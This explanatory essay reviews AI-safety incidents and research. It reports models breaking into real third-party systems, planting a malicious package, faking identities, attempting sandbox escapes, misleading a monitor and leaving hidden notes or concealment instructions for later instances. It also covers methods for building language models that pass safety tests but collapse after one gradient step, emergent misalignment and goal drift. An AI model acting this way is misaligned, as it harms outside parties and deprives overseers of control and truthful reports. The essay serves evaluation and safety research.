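Researchers also interrupted the transcript at many points to ask whether the model's actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model had committed itself to the malicious package, about 88% of its answers acknowledged the possibility. Within 200 actions, the figure fell to about 15%. Twice during the run, the software partly cleared the model's context by compressing it into a shorter version, but this had no reliable effect on the answers. Acknowledgements fell to almost nothing after the first compression and rose to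 about 40% after the second.

Making the internet look more real changed what Mythos 5 wrote more than what it did. Adding signs of a production system just before it committed to its plan raised from about 11% to 88% the share of replays in which it said the target might be real. It still went ahead in roughly 45% of them. Only a line stating outright that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route. In 22% of those replays, it looked for a simulated place to upload the package instead.

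A reminder to stay within scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it was the last thing in the context, but in only 40% when the model had taken three more turns since the reminder. Anthropic observed the same pattern in the other two incidents and suspects a "momentum effect", in which a model continues a course of action because it has already been following it. Since the effect appeared in three different models with frozen weights, it is more likely a standing tendency that only long tests can reveal than a change of values. Within one long session, the two look much alike.

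The conditions that mattered varied from model to model. Opus 4.7 had already identified the company as real, so further proof made no difference, and a test that varied only how real the target looked would have revealed little about the model. A banner saying that access was not permitted cut the share of replays in which it touched the company's system from about 69% to 23%, and a firm note from the operator cut it to zero. When its instructions offered a way to stop without penalty, the research model abandoned its task in every replay, within four turns of losing its target. Without that option, its decision to leave the real company alone seems to have been luck, since it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays from that point.

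These experiments have weaknesses. The replays kept the model's earlier misconduct in its context, which may have encouraged more of it, and other language models graded most of the results. Anthropic also searched the models' internal states for doubts the models had not written down. It found some signs of such doubts in Mythos 5 but regards the evidence as inconclusive.

A bad action may also have an innocent cause. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* describes how Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. It had been told to carry out example tasks on random web pages, and one page had a tip form. *If we had a misalignment warning shot, would we be able to tell?* points out that researchers who have examined worrying behaviour closely have mostly found benign explanations. In the Mythos 5 case, Anthropic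 started with a benign explanation that became less convincing on closer examination. Even so, Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned exercise and no attempt to hide anything. Its audits had missed the model's willingness to finish a task at other people's expense.

### The replication and its limits

To find out how common this behaviour was, Anthropic built a simulated exercise whose only solution lay outside the stated scope. A language model acting as an automated auditor simulated the environment. Anthropic counted a run as severely harmful if the model did something like faking an identity, planting a malicious package, deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. Over 150 runs, Mythos 5 did so in 82%, Claude Opus 5 in 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%. A second set of scenarios, in ordinary software work, tested whether models would try to escape a sandbox, which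 is meant to isolate them from other systems.

| Model | Severely harmful action in capture-the-flag | Attempted sandbox escape |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The 82% figure is the strongest evidence that Mythos 5 had this tendency at release. Fresh copies without the original run's history kept doing similar things. If one peculiar sequence of events had caused the incident, the behaviour should have been rare in new runs.

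Anthropic warns against taking the rates at face value. The auditor actively tried to bring out bad behaviour, so a fixed environment would probably produce lower rates. Nobody knows how often real users set impossible tasks with unclear permissions. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, which the auditor's messages may have revealed. Anthropic also doubts that the results rank the models precisely. If the runs were independent, sampling error alone is about seven percentage points either way for the two newer models, so their results are indistinguishable. The ranking also depends on the scenario, since Sonnet 4.6 was the most likely to attempt an escape but had a fairly low rate in the other exercise.

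Anthropic says that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It had seen milder forms. Claude Fable 5 had talked itself into price-fixing in a business simulation, and Claude Mythos Preview had searched for users' credentials. So the audits had found the tendency but not how severe it could become. Anthropic had never tested its models on a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its scope.

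Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which included early versions of some exercises that reward a model for accepting a legitimate obstacle. The version without them scored slightly worse on the alignment evaluations, but the gap was within the variation that Anthropic had seen between earlier training runs. Anthropic chose the version without the exercises because employees found it much more usable. The company now calls removing the exercises a mistake and thinks that it probably contributed to the model's misalignment. A drop in average scores small enough to look like noise can accompany severe misbehaviour in a situation that the evaluations did not include. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview had called that model the company's best-aligned so far by essentially every measure, but warned that its rare misaligned actions could be very concerning.

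So far the main account of these incidents comes from Anthropic, the developer. Anthropic has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, initially for eight weeks, with access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees who are allowed to share confidential information. In July, METR had outlined the questions such an investigation should answer and the access it might need. METR does not appear to have published findings from the investigation by early November. It released a report on Anthropic on 5 November, but that report concerns the use of AI in research, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes it as separate from the inquiry into the hacking.

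The new terms are much broader than those of METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report. For that review, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the report, and Anthropic could veto publication, though it made no redactions. Incidents of this kind are not limited to one company. According to The Decoder, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI contributed models to a METR report in May that documented 44 cases of agents deliberately acting against their users' intentions.

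### How much a run of clean tests can bound

Suppose that evaluators had thought of the right exercise, run it many times and seen no failure. If each run fails independently with probability p, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate that remains plausible at the 95% level is the p for which that chance equals 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If a model completes 3,000 test runs without a failure, the rule of three puts the upper limit on its failure rate at about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. The model could therefore fail in 1,000 of its first million sessions after release without contradicting the test results.

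For some harms, even one failure is too many. To keep the chance of any failure in a million sessions below 5%, the chance of failure per session, p, must be below about one in 19.5 million, and showing that takes about 58 million clean runs. If each run lasted ten hours, the length of the shortest run in Anthropic's incidents, the tests would take about 66,000 years of agent time. Evaluators can run many copies at once, but not enough to complete that much testing on realistic tasks.

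The same arithmetic applies in aviation. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Ricky Butler and George Finelli (1993) considered programs that must fail no more than about once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, one machine would have to run for about 340,000 years without a failure to establish that rate. To avoid such a long test, several teams could write the program separately, and the system could follow the majority of the versions. The calculated reliability then depends on the versions failing independently, and Butler and Finelli argued that no feasible experiment could establish independence to the required degree.

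Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion by another route in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They asked what someone with no strong prior opinion should believe after watching a system run for t hours without a failure. The answer is that it has about an even chance of running for another t hours without one. For separate sessions, if every failure rate was equally plausible beforehand, the chance that the next m sessions are clean after n clean tests is

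(n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

After 3,000 clean tests, the chance that the next million sessions will all be clean is only 0.3%. Raising it to 95% would take about 19 million tests. That is fewer than 58 million because this calculation is for a slightly different question, but it is still far too many to run. Someone who starts with good reasons for optimism needs fewer tests, but then the conclusion depends mostly on those reasons. Littlewood and Strigini examined the usual ones, including a good development process and experience with similar products, and found that they could not make up the difference. Anthropic's arguments from its training methods and earlier models are of the same type.

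### Dependence and unrepresentative tests

The rule of three assumes that runs are independent, but runs of a language model rarely are. Take 3,000 runs made up of 100 scenarios repeated 30 times each. If two runs of the same scenario have a correlation of 0.5, the 3,000 runs carry about as much information as 194 independent ones, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.1% to about 1.5%. Anthropic's new test of biased reasoning uses 12 scenarios with five runs each. If all 60 runs had been independent and free of failures, the upper bound would have been about 5%. If repeated runs of a scenario always gave the same result, it would have been 22%.

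Dependence between decisions also affects how long a model continues after its first mistake. The research model had a 5.5% chance of backing off within ten actions. If each stretch of ten were independent, it would more likely than not have stopped within 130 actions. If its decisions were strongly correlated, it might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth. The same uncertainty applies across a deployment. Every instance has the same weights, so a situation that many users meet on one day could produce many failures at once.

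Unrepresentative tests weaken the bound on a model's failure rate more than dependent tests do. Suppose a model fails only in one type of situation, which makes up a fraction f of test runs and g of real sessions. Then n clean runs bound the failure rate in real use at (g/f) × 3/n. If the situation is ten times as common in use as in testing, the bound is ten times as high. If evaluators never thought of the situation, f is zero and no number of clean runs gives a bound.

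Anthropic's searches illustrate how much the choice of situation matters. The company eventually scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, many of them from training and from tests that had nothing to do with hacking. The four incidents comprised seven runs, about one per 70 million transcripts. In the simulated exercise, Mythos 5's rate of severe harm was 82%. The two figures cover different models and kinds of behaviour, and the auditor raised the second. Still, someone who saw only the first would have thought the tendency negligible.

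Tests are especially likely to leave out long sessions. *Beyond Static Snapshots* (Henry, 2026) distinguishes two faults in tests. Some use inputs that differ from real use, and others assess a single response although the deployed system acts over many steps. The Mythos 5 incident ran to almost 1,900 actions, during which the model's readiness to admit possible harm fell sharply. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, reports a similar warning from Anthropic that a model may handle a user's first message well and respond badly by the fifth. The company is now extending its alignment tests to impossible tasks, settings with several agents and runs of thousands of turns. Wider coverage raises f for the situations that somebody has thought of.

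### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. The usual worry is that this recognition will make the model behave better than it otherwise would. If a model recognises 90% of its tests and never misbehaves in those, 3,000 runs without misbehaviour include only 300 informative ones, and the upper bound on its misbehaviour rate rises tenfold to 1%. If it recognises them all, the tests provide no evidence about its conduct elsewhere. Anthropic looks for unstated awareness in its models, and for Mythos Preview it also tried suppressing the internal representations associated with that awareness.

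The capture-the-flag replication found the opposite effect, with models doing more harm when they thought that nothing was real. In 76% of the runs in which Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, it seemed to treat the whole environment as simulated. In the other 24%, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but took the people in it for bots or actors. Its written reasoning in these runs never described both the infrastructure and the people as real.

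If a model is harmful only in simulations, and correctly identifies them, its failure rate in tests exaggerates the danger in use. But in the original incident, Mythos 5 treated the real internet as a simulation for hours. Anthropic suggests a possible cause is that most training environments are simulated, so a model that is unsure may lean towards concluding that it is in a simulation. A test that a model recognises can therefore make the model look safer or more dangerous than it is, and a correction that assumes one direction may make the estimate worse.

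A model's answers to evaluators also depend on who it thinks will read them. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers to one follow-up question, and in 27% when the question was presented as a private note that operators would not see. Its reasoning also misled an automated monitor. Interviews are therefore a poor substitute for watching what the model does.

### Forecasting failures that no test has produced

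A test run with no failures can still help forecast rare ones. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Erik Jones, Meg Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that each test query produces a given bad output, even if that probability is tiny. They then track how the largest of these probabilities grow as the number of queries increases. They use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with events such as record floods, to extend the trend to a much larger number of queries. This method can distinguish between two models that the rule of three would treat alike, such as two that both pass 3,000 tests when the worst query fails once in a billion attempts for one and once in a thousand for the other. Jones and colleagues report useful forecasts for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested, for behaviours that included power-seeking choices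 and help with dangerous chemistry.

This makes better use of each test and partly closes the gap between thousands of test runs and millions of real sessions. The forecast assumes that real queries are like the tested ones but more numerous. A developer could use it to learn that agent A hides its errors once in 100,000 ordinary sessions. It would be much less informative about the session that follows a deleted database and an angry manager, unless the sample included similar sessions. Agent B's weights changed that week, so the developer would have to estimate its probabilities again.

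## What a single weight update can do to a model's values

Agent B began hiding its errors after its software learned from one bad session. Whether one session could change a real model this much depends on how training alters the model's weights. In one gradient step, the training software runs the model on a batch of examples and measures its error as a single number, the loss. It then computes the gradient, which records how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. A multiplier called the step size controls how far the weights move. Ordinary training takes hundreds or thousands of steps.

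Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* that no test of a well-behaved model's answers can rule out that one training step on harmless data would corrupt it. They also built language models that pass standard safety tests but fail them after one step.

### Alignment before and after an update

Bakman and colleagues start with a set O of forbidden pairs. Each pair (x, y) consists of an input and an output that the model must not give in reply, such as a question about making a bomb and a set of usable instructions. A model f with weights θ is statically aligned if it never gives a forbidden output:

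f_θ(x) ≠ y for every (x, y) in O

Now suppose that someone updates the model on a dataset V, using a loss L and a step size α. One gradient step changes the weights to

θ⁺ = θ − α∇L(θ; V)

The model is robustly aligned with respect to V if the updated version also avoids every forbidden pair, whatever the step size. This requirement is modest because it covers only one step, while fine-tuning takes many. Allowing any step size makes it more demanding, since a large enough step would wreck any network. But the result doesn't depend on extreme steps, because the proof works with a step size fixed in advance.

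In a black-box test, the evaluator chooses inputs and sees outputs but has no access to the weights. The theorem is that, for any non-empty O and V and under some mild technical conditions, static alignment does not imply robust alignment, and no black-box test can certify robust alignment, even with unlimited queries. An evaluator who checked every possible input would still have no guarantee about the model after its next update. V can be a single harmless example unrelated to the forbidden pairs.

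### Two networks that compute the same function

The theorem holds because different weights can compute the same function yet respond differently to the same gradient step. A made-up network with two weights, f(x) = w₁·w₂·x, illustrates this. The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both have a product of 1, so with either pair the network returns every input unchanged.

Suppose we train each network for one step of size 0.1 on the example x = 1, y = 1.1, with the loss ½(f − y)². Both networks output 1, so both have an error of −0.1. The gradient for each weight is the error multiplied by the other weight.

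| | Weights (1, 1) | Weights (10, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Output for x = 1 before the step | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient for w₁ | −0.1 | −0.01 |
| Gradient for w₂ | −0.1 | −1 |
| Weights after the step | (1.01, 1.01) | (10.001, 0.2) |
| Output for x = 1 after the step | about 1.02 | about 2.00 |

The first network's output moves slightly towards the target of 1.1. The second network's output overshoots it by a wide margin, because its large first weight produces a large gradient for its second weight, which doubles. If 2 were a forbidden answer to the input 1, both networks would pass every test before the update, but the second network would break the rule after training on an example with a target of 1.1.

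The full proof applies the same trick to matrices. Bakman and colleagues replace the aligned network with an equivalent simpler one and write its last layer as a product of two matrices, W₂W₁. For any invertible matrix A, they can change W₁ to A⁻¹W₁ and W₂ to W₂A. The two changes cancel, so the output stays the same for every input. The gradients do change, and after one step of size η the output for an input x₀ is

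f⁺(x₀) = f(x₀) − η(x̄ᵀx₀)W₂SW₂ᵀ − ηx̄ᵀW₁ᵀS⁻¹W₁x₀ + c

Here S = AAᵀ, x̄ is the sum of the training inputs weighted by the model's errors on them, and c does not depend on A. The network's designer can choose S so that the two middle terms make f⁺(x₀) equal a forbidden output. In the two-weight example, S is a single number, and the output after the step can be anything from about 1.02 upwards. With at least two hidden units, the designer can reach any value.

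One technical condition is that the model must make some error on V, because if it already fits the data perfectly, the gradient is zero and nothing changes. A second theorem shows that one step can bring out up to h − 1 forbidden pairs at once in a network with h hidden units, so the amount of misbehaviour a network can hide grows in proportion to its width.

These existence results show that a well-behaved network has a counterpart that behaves the same way until a single update overturns its behavior, but they don't estimate how often training produces such a network. They also don't apply to a model whose weights stay fixed, or to a developer who, like Cursor, tests every updated version. They are a reason not to rely on old test results after an update. For example, a firm might download an open-weight model with good published scores, fine-tune it on its own documents, and assume the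 scores still hold.

### Language models built to fail after one step

A language model is far more complicated than a product of two matrices, so Bakman and colleagues also tried to produce the effect in practice. They trained two small open-weight models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, to behave well only until someone updated them. The update was one gradient step on 32 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers.

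They tested jailbreak safety, honesty and privacy. For safety, they gave the models harmful requests, and another model judged whether the responses were safe. For honesty, they asked trivia questions and counted correct answers, since they had prepared the fragile versions to lie after the update. For privacy, they tested the models on facts about fictional authors that the models were supposed to have forgotten. The table gives results for the fragile versions before any update and after one step on various datasets. Its safety figures come from AdvBench, which contains 500 harmful instructions, and its honesty figures come from TriviaQA.

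| Data for the one step | Safe responses: Llama | Safe responses: Mistral | Correct answers: Llama | Correct answers: Mistral | Private facts recovered: Llama | Private facts recovered: Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 95% | 55% | 61% | 0% | 0% |
| The same 32 Alpaca examples | 9% | 4% | 6% | 13% | 100% | 100% |
| Different Alpaca examples | 9% | 23% | 8% | 14% | 100% | 100% |
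| Dolly (other instructions) | 22% | 8% | 53% | 19% | 100% | 18% |
| GSM8K (maths problems) | 92% | 85% | 55% | 53% | 0% | 0% |

The ordinary Llama model gave 97% to 99% safe responses on AdvBench before and after all these steps, so the data alone did not cause the collapse. The fragile versions also kept most of their general knowledge, so it is unlikely that the update had simply broken them. But their training had prepared them for Alpaca, and a step on maths problems mostly failed to cause the collapse.

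Step size mattered too. The versions in the table were built for a step size of 0.0001. When Bakman and colleagues tried to build models that would fail at a tenth of that, the models either did poorly on the tests before the update or changed little after it. A Llama model built for 0.0001 also failed at every larger size they tried, up to 0.001. Even after 200 more steps of harmless training on different Alpaca examples, only 32% of its responses on AdvBench were safe.

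Bakman and colleagues also claim that more can be hidden in larger models. They tested this by hiding random sequences in Llama that would appear only after an update. The number of sequences they could hide grew roughly in line with the number of trainable weights. But they varied the number of weights by changing the size of an add-on to one 3-billion-parameter model, so the experiment supports the theory without comparing small models with large ones.

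The researchers had to train the fragile models deliberately, which they acknowledge is the main limit of their work. They do not claim that ordinary training commonly produces such models, and whether it ever does is an open question. They think milder versions, such as misalignment after many harmless updates or a few malicious ones, may occur naturally.

The experiments also fall short of the theorem. The twin in the proof gives exactly the same answers as the original, but the trained models do not, so a sufficiently thorough test might in principle tell them apart. Bakman and colleagues reply that whoever builds a fragile model can include any fixed benchmark in its training. This is a good reason to distrust a public benchmark when the supplier may be malicious, but a weaker objection to questions the supplier has never seen.

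An operator who replayed the history of a failure on the tested version of one of the fragile models would also draw the wrong conclusion. That version would behave well, which would suggest that the model's values had shifted, even though someone had planted the failure before release. Behaviour alone can show when such a model changed, but not who or what was responsible.

### Emergent misalignment

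Researchers have also studied models that nobody had prepared to fail. In the best-known study, from 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on thousands of examples of code with security flaws. The models had already had safety training, and the new examples involved only programming, but the fine-tuned models sometimes gave misaligned answers to unrelated prompts, including remarks as simple as "I am bored". The researchers called this emergent misalignment. It matters for continual learning because a developer who tested the updated model only on code might not notice that its behaviour had changed elsewhere.

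*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that models trained on insecure code often gave answers that were incoherent as well as misaligned. Other researchers therefore built cleaner datasets of bad advice on subjects such as money and car maintenance, and training on these also caused broad misalignment. Soligo and colleagues propose that this happens because a general tendency to misbehave is easier to learn, and more stable, than one confined to a single subject.

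In their own experiments, mostly on Qwen models with 32 billion parameters, Zhang and colleagues found that misalignment usually increased as the model learned the narrow data and its loss fell. In some runs, the loss fell quickly and then levelled off. None of the training schedules they tried taught the narrow task equally well with meaningfully less misalignment. They also trained models on real answers to chemistry questions from a public forum. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment than the most upvoted ones. But even the most upvoted answers caused some, possibly through catastrophic forgetting, so a developer cannot assume that good data is safe.

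The effect varied by question, and a misaligned model's harmlessness score could be as low as 73 on some and as high as 99 on others. An evaluator who checked an updated model with only a few questions might happen to pick ones it still handled well.

Other work suggests that emergent misalignment is less robust than it first seemed. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that changing the format of the training data from advice to code, or the reverse, greatly reduced misalignment even though the content stayed the same. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also produced misalignment through narrow fine-tuning but found it highly sensitive to minor features of the data. Much of a misaligned model's apparent rapid recovery after a few good examples was an effect of response length. Once the researchers had made the lengths comparable, they could push models into misalignment and back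 repeatedly.

These findings affect both sides of the argument about testing. If the effect depends on format and length, many ordinary updates may never produce it. But a developer who doesn't know which features of the data matter will find it hard to predict which updates are dangerous. The developer also can't count on a few corrective examples to undo the damage.

### When values move during training

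Researchers studying emergent misalignment chose their training data because it was bad, or at least suspect. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) instead examines the ordinary process that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. This usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Next comes preference optimisation, in which the model learns which of two answers people prefer.

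Bhatia and colleagues wrote a test of 550 questions on 11 contested topics, including immigration, abortion and the death penalty. At intervals during training, they had the model answer each question five times, and GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting, opposing or neutral towards the topic. They treated the average probabilities of the three stances as the model's value on that topic. This is a narrower idea of values than a lasting tendency to sabotage or deceive, but it let them track changes throughout training.

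Supervised fine-tuning caused most of the change in values, and the change came early in the run. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters became much more neutral on immigration when trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The probability of a neutral answer rose by 0.38 and was close to its peak after 9% of the run, or about 540 steps and 69,000 examples. The same model trained on Alpaca became more supportive of immigration instead. Each shift matched the most common stance in the dataset, as 72% of the relevant WildChat conversations were neutral and 67% of the relevant Alpaca examples were supportive. People normally use both datasets to teach a model to follow instructions, not to change its politics.

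Preference optimisation on two standard datasets changed much less. Bhatia and colleagues describe the drift as minimal, but one of the three algorithms they tried raised support for action on climate change by 0.27. They suspected the drift was small because the preferred and rejected answers in these datasets differ mostly in style and rarely in values. To check, they generated two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and one opposing it. With this data, DPO raised the probability of support for immigration by 0.53, while PPO, which penalises a model for moving away from its starting point, hardly changed it.

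So the risk of an update depends on what the examples imply about values and how strongly the algorithm holds the model to its earlier behaviour. A developer cannot judge that risk from the update's purpose or the name of the method. According to Bhatia and colleagues, a later blog post by Engels and colleagues on Google's Gemini reports a similar pattern for safety, with supervised fine-tuning as the main influence.

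### How much training the changes took

The published cases differ greatly in how much training they involved and in how far the researchers had arranged the result. The table includes an attack by Xie and colleagues, which Bakman and colleagues cite.

| Change | Amount of training | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| Collapse of safety, honesty or privacy (Bakman and colleagues) | 1 step on 32 harmless examples | Researchers had prepared the model to fail |
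| Loss of refusals (Xie and colleagues) | As few as 10 harmless examples, overfitted | Deliberate attack |
| Emergent misalignment (Betley and colleagues) | Thousands of examples | Researchers chose flawed code |
| More support for immigration (Bhatia and colleagues) | 9,453 pairs of answers | Researchers made the pairs disagree about values |
| More neutrality on immigration (Bhatia and colleagues) | About 69,000 examples | Ordinary fine-tuning |

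None of these is a natural case of one example changing a model's values. The closest is the effect of a single step on the ordinary Mistral model, which nobody had prepared to fail. Its share of safe responses on AdvBench fell from 85% to 79% after one step on either Dolly or the maths problems. That step used a batch of examples, and it weakened the model's refusals only slightly, far less than in the fragile version, where they collapsed.

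The absence of a natural case is only moderate evidence that one example cannot overturn a model's values. Bhatia and colleagues saved copies of the WildChat models every 500 steps, and each step used 128 examples, so the models saw 64,000 examples between measurements. A sudden change caused by one of them would have looked the same as a gradual change caused by all of them. To settle the matter, someone would have to compare copies of a model saved immediately before and after individual examples. They would need to choose unusual examples as well as typical ones, because Alpaca is unlikely to contain a scenario with an angry manager and a deleted database.

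### Testing after trial updates

An evaluator who has the weights can update a copy of the model and retest it. In the two-weight example, a single trial update would expose the fragile network. Bakman and colleagues conclude that certification must consider the weights, the update rule or the model's behaviour after an update, and a trial update covers the third.

Their own results suggest that a trial could miss a fragile model if it used only one kind of data. In a second set of safety tests, GPT-4o-mini rated responses from 1 (safe) to 5 (harmful). The fragile Llama model built for a step size of 0.0001 averaged 1.3 on AdvBench before and after a step on maths problems, but 4.6 after a step on the Alpaca examples. An evaluator who had chosen maths as a typical harmless update would have passed it. The version built for a step size of 0.001 went from 1.0 to 4.9 after a step of that size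 on maths problems, so the same kind of trial would have caught it. Trying several kinds of data is therefore safer than trying one.

Trials can also raise false alarms. At the larger step size, one step on Dolly took the ordinary Mistral model from 1.6 to 4.2, although nobody had hidden anything in it. Bakman and colleagues found that this model broke down after updates of that size. Evaluators learn more from steps of the size the developer plans to use.

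A short trial may miss what a longer update would do. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes a way to prevent emergent misalignment by restraining certain internal features of a model during fine-tuning. The method worked well for one pass through the data, but misalignment returned when training continued, which a one-pass trial would have missed.

The number of updates is another difficulty. At Composer's pace, a developer would make about 870 updates in six months. By the rule of three, the developer would need about 51,000 trial updates on similar data, with no bad ones, to be 95% confident in advance that the chance of any bad update in that time is below 5%. Testing each new version when it arrives would take only 870 rounds of tests. Trial updates are more useful when the tester won't see later versions, such as when a company publishes weights for others to fine-tune.

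With access to the weights, an evaluator can sometimes predict the effect of a step without taking it. Let g_V be the gradient of the loss on the training data, and g_H the gradient of the loss on a harmful output, which is low when the model is likely to produce that output. For a small step of size α, the loss on the harmful output changes by approximately

−α(g_V · g_H)

If the two gradients point in similar directions, training on V makes the harmful output more likely. In the two-weight example, where 2 is the forbidden answer, g_V · g_H is 0.2 for the balanced network and about 10 for the fragile one. The evaluator could remove the danger by replacing the fragile network's weights (10, 0.1) with (1, 1), without changing any of its answers.

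It is unclear how well this carries over to language models. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) investigates whether the gradients of insecure-code examples align with the gradients of the harmful answers that models give after training on those examples. If they reliably do, a developer could screen data before an update. But the evaluator would have to know which harmful outputs to look for, and gradients approximate the effect of an update only when the step is small. *An Emergent Mirage* reports that neither the size of the gradients nor the direction of the weight changes consistently predicted when misalignment would begin.

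A model's internal activations can also partly predict the effects of fine-tuning. Using the activations for each question before fine-tuning, Zhang and colleagues could account for between 20% and 50% of the variation in how well the model did on those questions afterwards. They fitted their predictions to the results of earlier fine-tuning, so the method would help more with repeated, similar updates than with a new kind of update. A developer making similar updates could use it to choose which questions to ask first when testing the next version.

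Correcting a misaligned model by editing its internal activity has also proved unreliable. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* describes an attempt to remove a pattern of activity associated with misbehaviour from a model trained on bad medical advice. This reduced misalignment when the pattern came from the same model, but increased it when the pattern came from a sister model trained on insecure code. Training a model in advance to resist harmful updates has not solved the problem either. Bakman and colleagues cite work by Qi and colleagues in which attackers got past such defences by adapting to them.

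A trial before release probably wouldn't have helped with agent B, because nobody had thought of the session that changed it. The operator's best chance was to keep the old weights in service that week and test the new ones on ordinary tasks before switching. Agent B hid its mistakes on ordinary tasks too, so a test where it could make a mistake might well have caught the change.

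## Changes through context, memory and messages between instances

Agent B changed because its software trained it on one bad session, and few deployed systems are trained this way. If a coding agent's weights stay fixed, an engineer's angry message can affect the agent next month only if the message, or something the agent wrote because of it, is in its context then.

### What makes a change last

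An event can influence a model beyond a session's transcript if the model carries it into a summary or note. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (Das, Tay and colleagues, 2026) collects several such incidents. OpenAI's models wrote unauthorised instructions into their own summaries, including some to conceal mistakes. UK AISI reported a cyber test in which misaligned goals survived context compression. An early version of a Claude model left hidden notes for later instances.

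A comment in shared code reaches more agents than one agent's memory file does, because it enters the context of every agent that later opens the code, whichever company made the agent. Text on the public internet reaches the most agents, and its author often cannot withdraw it. A developer may also train a later model on that text, which would move the change from the context into the weights.

Text can change an agent's behavior without containing an instruction. Language models tend to continue the patterns in their input, so a transcript in which an agent skips safety checks makes another skipped check more likely. Redwood Research suggests that bad tendencies could spread between agents this way without any of them planning it.

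### Gradual pressure on coding agents

Goal drift is an agent's departure, over a long task, from the goal in its instructions. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues measured it in GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 (*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, 2026). They gave each agent a standing instruction that favoured one value over another, such as speed over security, and then 12 programming tasks in random order. In some conditions, comments in the code argued against the instruction. The mildest were tips from a fellow developer, and the most severe warned of fines and legal trouble. After each task, a program checked whether the agent's code broke the instruction. The researchers ran each condition ten times.

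GPT-5 mini showed the clearest drift, when it was instructed to put speed before security. It obeyed at first, but by the ninth task it broke the instruction in every run. There were only ten runs, so the true violation rate at that point could be as low as 74%, but the rise is hard to dismiss because a language model that looked for deliberate violations found the same trend. Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 rarely broke this instruction. An evaluator who checked GPT-5 mini's compliance only on the first task would have learned little about its behavior on the ninth.

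It is less clear that the models' values changed. Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini drifted mostly towards security and privacy. They stopped following instructions to hard-code passwords or export raw personal data, and seldom drifted the other way. They became less obedient, but the values they had from training seem to have held, which could count as evidence that values persist. Grok Code Fast 1 is a counterexample, because under pressure it drifted away from privacy and openly told the user that it was exporting records without anonymising them. Saebo and colleagues also point out that anyone who can add comments to the code could invent a security concern to steer an agent away from legitimate instructions.

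This is gradual change under repeated persuasion. The comments accumulated along with the tasks, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of a long context from the effect of repeating the same argument.

### A sharp change at a handover

Newer models can resist such pressure when they work alone and still pick up the drift of a weaker model whose work they continue. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, had agents manage a simulated hedge fund with instructions to maximise profit, while stakeholders sent messages about pollution. They scored drift at each step as

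drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (A − M)/T

where A is the money in stocks that suit the goal, M the money in stocks that suit the competing goal, and T the total budget. A fund with 80% in profitable stocks and 20% in environmental ones scores 0.2, and one entirely in environmental stocks scores 1.

Over 30 steps, the older GPT-4o-mini drifted, while the newer models drifted little or not at all. The researchers then put the transcript of GPT-4o-mini's drift in each newer model's context and had that model take over for ten more steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued the drift immediately. The versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reason before they act usually identified the right goal but struggled to return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently kept to the goal.

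Of the experiments on frozen models, this one comes closest to showing a single experience that sharply changes behaviour. Only the history changed, while the weights and instructions stayed the same. But the experience was 30 steps of another agent's conduct, and the researchers had picked a transcript in which that agent drifted. They also did not clear the context to see whether the effect outlasted it, so the result does not establish a value shift. The effect would presumably have disappeared once the context was cleared, since the weights were frozen and there was no memory file.

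Part of the drift seems to come from inertia. In another version of the experiment, the agents had to reduce emissions first and then pursue profit. Most newer models recognized when to switch and put new money into profitable stocks, but after taking over from GPT-4o-mini they often failed to sell the environmental stocks they already held. When the first phase lasted 32 steps, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift within ten steps of taking over. Ambiguous instructions also contributed. GPT-5-mini struggled until its prompt stated that the whole budget, including current holdings, had to serve the goal.

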